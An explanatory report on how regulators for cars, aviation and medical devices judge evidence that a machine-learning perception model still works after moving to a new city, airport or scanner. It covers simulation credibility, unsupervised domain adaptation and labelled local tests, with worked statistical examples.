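Suppose the company simulates 3,000 encounters with pedestrians and repeats 30 of them on a test track. The car stops an average of 4.0 metres before the pedestrian in the simulator and 3.4 metres before the dummy on the track. The company has to explain the difference and allow for it, perhaps by counting a simulated stop as a success only if the car stops at least a metre before the pedestrian. If all 30 track tests took place in dry daylight, they would not support the simulator's results for rain.

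Under the draft global regulation, authorities don't have to accept the manufacturer's own assessment. They can judge the test environment themselves and demand audits or further testing, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports combining simulation with track and road tests but objects to how the UN rules do it. It calls the credibility requirements extremely prescriptive, since some concern the qualifications of individual employees. It also complains that there is no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer can't tell when it has done enough. The second complaint seems stronger. Untrained staff can easily get misleading results from a simulator, which is a reason to ask about qualifications, but a company planning its tests does need to know how much validation is required.

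Regulators are still working out what to require of virtual tests that would replace some physical ones. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary of a UN workshop on the subject, the open issues included levels of credibility, uncertainty and safety margins.

### The right output for the wrong reason

A simulator can be misleading even when a network produces the same outputs on real and simulated images. A steering network might choose the same angle for a real street and its simulated copy, but rely on lane markings in the real image and an odd pattern in the sky in the simulated one. The agreement would then be a coincidence and might disappear in the next scene.

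Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, measure whether a network relies on the same parts of a real image and its synthetic version. They search for a small change to the real image's pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that change most are the ones the network relied on, and together they form an evidence map. The researchers make a second map for the synthetic image and calculate the average squared difference between the two. They also group the pixels by class, which can show, for example, that the network's reliance has shifted from the road towards buildings.

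The study tested three fixed networks, which predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. The real images were 96 frames from KITTI, each paired with a frame from Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated copy that follows the same camera path. Ten image generators each produced a synthetic version of every frame, which gave 2,880 comparisons across the three networks.

In 426 of these (15%), the synthetic image looked right and the network's output agreed well with its output for the real image, but the evidence maps differed strongly. On two further scenes that the generators had not been trained on, agreement between outputs was almost unrelated to agreement between maps, with rank correlations between −0.07 and −0.02.

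The method ranks the comparisons against one another, so "strongly" means strongly relative to the rest of this collection, and the 15% does not estimate how often simulation misleads. All the images come from a few scenes in one dataset, and for two of the three networks, two ways of computing the maps ranked the generators inconsistently. Stronger support for the measure comes from a control experiment, in which it detected a planted difference that did not show up in the agreement between outputs.

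Safaei and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate. Neither kind of agreement requires labels, so a network could score perfectly on both while missing the same pedestrian in the real and synthetic images.

The company couldn't apply the method directly to its move from Germany to Boston, because the method needs the same scene in both domains and no German street has an exact copy in Boston. The study also keeps the network fixed, whereas adaptation changes it. The company could instead build synthetic copies of Boston streets it had filmed and check whether its finished detector relied on the same evidence in both versions. A match would support its simulator, but would support its adaptation method only indirectly.

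Engineers could also compare evidence maps for the same Boston frame before and after adaptation. They would have good reason to worry if the detector relied on a pedestrian's outline before adaptation and on the crossing underneath afterwards. Sorting the evidence by class takes more care, because Safaei and colleagues used a segmentation network associated with Cityscapes for that step, and such a network might itself mislabel Boston streets.

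### A credibility assessment for adaptation

The right-hand column is inferred from the rules for simulators. No regulator has to treat adaptation results like simulation results, but a careful one might ask about the five properties.

| Property | For a simulator | For an adaptation method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which sensors, weather and road users it can reproduce | Which changes of city, sensor and weather it has handled |
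| Accuracy | Simulated results match track tests | Predicted error rates match labelled tests in target domains |
| Soundness | Code and input data are free of serious errors | Data are properly separated, and no undisclosed target labels guided the choice of model |
| Usability | Trained staff run it | Trained staff adapt the network and record every setting |
| Fitness for purpose | It covers the system's ODD | It works in the districts, weather and light where the car will drive |

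The soundness row would exclude much of the published work, because researchers so often chose their models using target labels. An assessor would want to see the complete procedure, including checkpoint selection, run as the company would run it in Boston.

The accuracy row is the hardest to satisfy. An adaptation method produces a network but doesn't predict its error rate, so the company would also need a way to estimate that rate from unlabelled images. It could then check the estimates against labelled tests in cities where it already operates.

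Suppose, with invented figures, that the company does this in five cities. The true error rates turn out to be 1, 3, 2, 6 and 2 percentage points higher than the estimates. The average shortfall is 2.8 points and the standard deviation 1.92. If Boston resembles a random draw from the same group of cities, and the shortfalls roughly follow a normal distribution, a 95% upper limit for the shortfall in Boston is

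2.8 + 2.13 × 1.92 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 7.3 points

The factor 2.13 comes from the t-distribution and accounts for the small sample of five cities. An estimated error rate of 4% in Boston would therefore support a claim that the true rate is below 11.3%.

That limit is far too loose for pedestrians, though it might be enough to decide whether supervised testing can begin. Adding more cities would tighten it, but only until it reflected the real variation between cities. If the estimates miss by 1 to 6 points depending on the city, we still couldn't tell from other cities' results where Boston falls in that range.

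A regulator would have most reason to question the assumption that Boston resembles the other cities. A manufacturer that uses a simulator shows that it matches reality by physically testing the system it wants approved. The equivalent for adaptation is a labelled sample from Boston. The company could use the adaptation evidence to make that sample smaller, for example by deciding which conditions need the most attention. Without any labelled sample, it would be asking the regulator to accept a tool that nobody had checked in Boston.

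### Taking an approved system to a new city

According to a document on AI in vehicles summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining a system creates a new version, which the manufacturer must verify, validate and assess again, then install under the UN rules for software updates. The document does not appear to be binding, but if regulators take the same view, a detector adapted by retraining on Boston video would not keep an approval based on the German version's test results. A separate UN reference document on AI is due in June 2027.

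A company that adapted a separate network to each of 40 cities would have 40 versions to validate. It could instead train a single network on video from all 40 cities, but each update might change the network's behaviour in every city. The company would have to weigh the training labels it saved against this extra testing.

Test-time adaptation, which improved path planning in Singapore, fits this approach even less well. According to the same document, regulated safety systems do not learn step by step while in use. A network that adjusts itself during a drive would differ from the version the manufacturer tested.

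Regulators are also discussing systems in which one network handles everything from the camera image to the steering. In October 2026 Japan proposed reviewing the rules for these systems, because engineers have trouble determining how the systems reach decisions or what caused an accident. A company using such a system would have no separate pedestrian detector to test, so even more of its evidence would have to come from how the whole car behaves in the new city.

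Robotaxi operators already gather local evidence in stages. In a new city, Waymo has typically begun with employees driving the cars by hand to record and map the streets. The cars then drive themselves with a trained specialist behind the wheel, then carry employees with nobody behind the wheel, and later carry members of the public. Waymo says the evidence it reviews before a release includes hazard analysis, simulation and supervised driving on public roads. It has not published a pass mark, such as a maximum miss rate for pedestrians, so outsiders can't tell how much local evidence it considers enough.

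This sequence allows for adaptation. Developers could train the network on video from the first stage before the supervised stage begins, and the specialists' interventions would then expose some of the remaining mistakes.

None of the rules, comments and meeting papers discussed here describes an authority accepting UDA results in place of labelled local tests. An authority could have done so without the public learning of it, because these documents are not a register of approvals and manufacturers seldom publish a full safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that the UN rules could put confidential business information at risk.

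## What do aviation and medical-device authorities accept as evidence?

Aviation and medical-device authorities have written more than car regulators about the data behind a learned system, including what must happen when the system moves to a new place or works with new equipment. An aviation example would be a camera system that finds the runway during an approach and is approved for one airport. A medical example would be a model that flags suspected tumours on brain scans, which a hospital wants to use with another maker's MRI scanner. In both cases, developers could adapt the network to unlabelled images from the new domain, as the car company could with its Boston video.

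### Aviation rules still in draft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a concept paper on machine learning, the second issue of which dates from March 2024. EASA presents it as a first set of objectives on which to base later rules. The next steps were a rulemaking proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026).

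EASA is responding to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with its rulemaking proposal. EASA explained in Halldale's aviation training article *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation rules. In September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for each domain of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

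Industry is writing its own standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the target for publication was June 2026, according to the slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

### What the test data must cover

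EASA distinguishes the conditions in which the whole system operates from the operational design domain (ODD) of its learned component. For the runway detector, the component's ODD would include weather and time of day, as well as image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. This ODD can be narrower than the system's operating conditions, for example by excluding heavy rain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) uses categories of data to work out how the system might be affected. Its approach is one of the main foundations of the draft industry standard.

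The data must be complete, covering the relevant combinations of conditions, and representative, containing them in the right proportions. EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing each parameter's range into intervals and counting the images in each cell of the resulting grid. With ten parameters and five intervals each, the grid has almost 9.8 million cells. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls producing this kind of evidence a significant engineering hurdle. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the literature still lacks a comprehensive process that meets both requirements.

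EASA expects developers to cover all pairs of ODD parameters when they measure the network's performance. Suppose the runway detector's ODD has three levels of light, four kinds of weather, two runway surfaces, three distances and three approach angles. There are 216 full combinations but only 89 pairs of values, such as snow at night or snow on concrete. Pairs are much easier to cover, but a test could include all 89 without showing a snowy concrete runway at night, and so miss a failure that occurs only in that combination.

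Developers can often check a test set's proportions without labels. Suppose 20% of landings at the airport happen at night, but only 8 of the 100 approaches in the test set do. By a chi-square test, a random sample would differ at least this much about 0.3% of the time, so the set is probably unrepresentative. The developers need only the time of each approach to run this check.

Images also differ in ways that nobody can list in advance, such as the buildings and fields around a runway. For these, EASA describes a "distribution discriminator", a function that estimates how likely a dataset is to come from the intended conditions. EASA explicitly gives unlabelled images a role here, noting that they are enough to check the discriminator. But the discriminator, like the classifier that tells Boston images from German ones, tests only the data, so it can't show whether the detector finds the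 runway.

### Labels and synthetic images

Under the concept paper, people or software may label data, but the labels must meet quality requirements the developer has set. EASA calls for special care in checking the ground-truth labels.

Runway labels could be much cheaper than pedestrian labels. Surveyors know where the corners of the runway are, so software can calculate where they should appear in an image from the aircraft's recorded position and orientation. But at a distance of three kilometres, even a heading error of 0.1 degrees shifts the calculated runway sideways by about five metres, a ninth of the width of a 45-metre runway. People would therefore have to check a sample of the labels, preferably in several kinds of weather and at several distances.

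An AI model could label the images instead. EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that it is reliable enough) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If safety work relies on unchecked output, the tool should be qualified. A developer who used an unchecked model to label the test set would presumably have to justify that model too.

For safety-related systems, the test set must share no data points with the sets used for training and tuning, though EASA might accept some overlap for less critical systems. The test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as for conditions at or beyond the limits of the aircraft's normal flight. Developers may also use synthetic images to fill other gaps in their data.

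EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slower, more detailed simulations. Their test data can come entirely from the detailed simulation, because their task is to reproduce its results. The exception wouldn't cover a runway detector, which has to work on real runways.

### A runway detector at a second airport

EASA considers almost exactly this case under the heading "change of installation", where a function approved for one airport needs approval for another. The developer can reuse some of the earlier work but must repeat the rest.

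| Reusable from the first airport | Needed again for the second |
|---|---|
| Data quality requirements | Data collection to cover differences in the ODD |
| Description of the network's architecture | Labelling and checks on the labels |
| Requirements for the training process | Separate training, tuning and test sets |
| Qualification of the training environment | Performance, stability and robustness tests |

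This comes close to ruling out adaptation as a replacement for local labels, at least in aviation. The developer would have to collect and label images that reflect how the second airport differs from the first. The extra work would presumably be smaller if the first approval had covered many airports and the second airport lay within the same tested ODD.

The developer could still adapt the network to unlabelled video, but it is unclear how EASA would classify the method. The concept paper covers transfer learning, in which developers retrain an existing network for a new task, but defines it as part of supervised learning. All the training objectives therefore apply to it, including those on label quality. If the pseudo-labels count as automatic labels, the developer has to show that they are accurate enough, which would be very hard without true labels for at least a sample of the images.

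For unsupervised learning, by contrast, EASA explicitly requires labels only for the test set. This would suit UDA well, but for now EASA limits such learning to components with a low assurance level, which in aircraft means level D or E. Aircraft levels run from A, for components whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. A failure at level D has only minor consequences. A system that pilots relied on to find the runway would probably need a higher level.

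EASA also suggests gathering more evidence about an unsupervised model by labelling the datasets and training a supervised model that mirrors it. The developer would then lose the savings from not labelling the training data.

The draft industry standard goes up to level C, but its first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. UDA doesn't fit neatly into either of EASA's categories, and it isn't clear from the SAE International and EUROCAE slides whether the standard would cover it. Test-time adaptation is easier to classify because the system keeps learning while in use, which EASA does not currently accept.

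### The true diagnosis

In medicine, too, the labels for test images have to be more reliable than a model's predictions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the accepted true answer the reference standard. In its guidance on computer-aided detection in radiology, last revised in 2022, the FDA accepts several sources for this standard, including biopsies, follow-up examinations and the judgement of expert clinicians. In January 2025 it published broader draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. Both documents are non-binding recommendations.

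For the brain-scan model, a biopsy may be the best evidence that a patient has a tumour, but surgeons don't take biopsies from people who seem healthy. A test set of only biopsied patients would leave out most people without tumours, and perhaps those whose tumours doctors had overlooked. The manufacturer could combine biopsies with follow-up scans and a panel of radiologists, who would judge the images without seeing the model's output. The manufacturer would also have to explain how the panel settled disagreements.

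The test patients should resemble the device's intended patients, and the scans should reflect the range of equipment and hospitals. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles for machine learning in medicine. Under these principles, manufacturers have to consider patients, image acquisition and sites as possible links between training and test data. Two scans of the same patient, even years apart, should therefore not be split between the training and test data. If a model is moved to a new scanner, the manufacturer needs separate results for that scanner.

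### An imaging model on a new scanner

In the United States, a manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

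In a plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, gives a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It also sets pass marks in advance, and a modified model that misses one should not go into use. A plan could cover support for a new scanner if the device's intended use stays the same.

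Suppose the plan requires the model to find at least 90% of tumours on the new scanner, with the whole 95% confidence interval above that figure. The manufacturer tests it on scans of 200 patients with tumours, and it finds the tumour in 190, or 95%. The interval is about 91% to 98%, so the model passes. If it had found 186, or 93%, the interval would have started below 90% and the manufacturer could not have released the update. The protocol would also need a limit on false alarms, tested on patients without tumours.

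If a tenth of the patients sent for a scan have tumours, finding 200 patients with tumours by random sampling takes about 2,000 scans. If the manufacturer searched only among patients the model flags, the measured sensitivity would always be 100%, so the manufacturer would need hospital records or a random sample.

The manufacturer could use unlabelled scans to adapt the model, to compare their noise and contrast with those of the old scans, or to look for unusual cases that the test should include. The labelled test would then show whether adaptation had worked. This test matters because label-free scores often picked much weaker models in medical experiments by Xiong and colleagues.

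### The same patient on two scanners

A change of scanner, unlike a move from Germany to Boston, also allows the same patient to be scanned on both machines. If the scans are close together in time, the diagnosis applies to both. The manufacturer could therefore invite patients with a known diagnosis for a second scan and get labelled images from the new scanner without a new biopsy. This is practical with MRI but harder to justify with CT, which exposes patients to ionising radiation.

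Even pairs of scans without a diagnosis provide some information. Whenever the model is wrong on the new scan, it either made the same mistake on the old scan or gave a different answer there. For a model that answers only "tumour" or "no tumour", this means that

error rate on new scanner ≤ error rate on old scanner + share of patients whose answer changes

If the model is wrong for 4% of patients on the old scanner, and its answer changes for 3% of patients on the new scanner, its error rate on the new scanner is at most 7%, apart from sampling error. Unlike the estimates from unpaired images, this limit needs no assumption about how the scanners differ, but the patients scanned on both machines must come from the same population as those in the earlier labelled test.

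The limit is a much weaker bound on missed tumours. If a tenth of the patients have tumours, and every changed answer is a tumour found on the old scanner but missed on the new one, the model's sensitivity falls by 30 percentage points. Ruling this out would require labelled patients with tumours. A manufacturer could propose paired scans as supporting evidence, but they would be a poor substitute for the test on 200 patients.

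The FDA's 2023 guidance on computational modelling explains how to show that a physics-based simulation is credible enough to support a submission, but it does not cover stand-alone machine-learning models. A simulated scan with a tumour of known size could help test the brain model, but the manufacturer would have to show that the simulation reproduced the new scanner's images well enough for that test.

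### May developers choose any adaptation method?

For a first submission, the FDA largely leaves the choice of training method to the manufacturer. It asks how the developers built the model, but much of the evidence concerns how well the finished device performs on labelled data from independent patients. A manufacturer could train the model with UDA and submit its results on those data.

A change control plan gives the manufacturer less choice of adaptation method, because the plan has to describe the retraining. A manufacturer whose protocol specified adversarial alignment might need new authorisation to use self-training instead, even if the new model passed the same test. But a plan can include automatic updates and versions adapted to individual hospitals, which is more adaptation in service than EASA currently allows.

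In addition to a passing test result, the aviation regulator EASA expects evidence that the training process is repeatable and stable when developers replace some of the data, start from different random weights or change the settings. A method whose success on rare classes varied from run to run, as DAFormer's did at first, would have trouble meeting this objective, even if one of the trained networks did very well on the test set.

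Authorities look at the process partly because tests can't establish the low failure rates that aviation requires. For large aircraft, the usual limit for a "major" failure, the kind associated with level C, is one per 100,000 flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 30 years for ten test aircraft each flying 1,000 hours a year.

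EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a network might do in service than in development. One classical bound is

gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

where N is the number of training examples, d measures how complex the family of models is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With d at one million and ten million training images, the gap could be as large as 55 percentage points. Even with a billion images it could be 9 points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and that tighter ones, which don't depend on the model's complexity, require a large test set. The classical bound also assumes that training and operational data come from the same distribution, so for a network trained mainly on another airport it wouldn't hold at all.

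The FDA can rely more on the final test partly because the error rates at issue are much higher than in aviation. A test on a few hundred patients can show whether a model finds 90% of tumours, and a radiologist usually looks at the scan as well. The limit of one missed pedestrian in 1,000 from the Boston example falls between the aviation and medical cases. Testing it would take thousands of labelled encounters, which is expensive but possible, so a car regulator could reasonably leave the choice of adaptation method open and require the local test.
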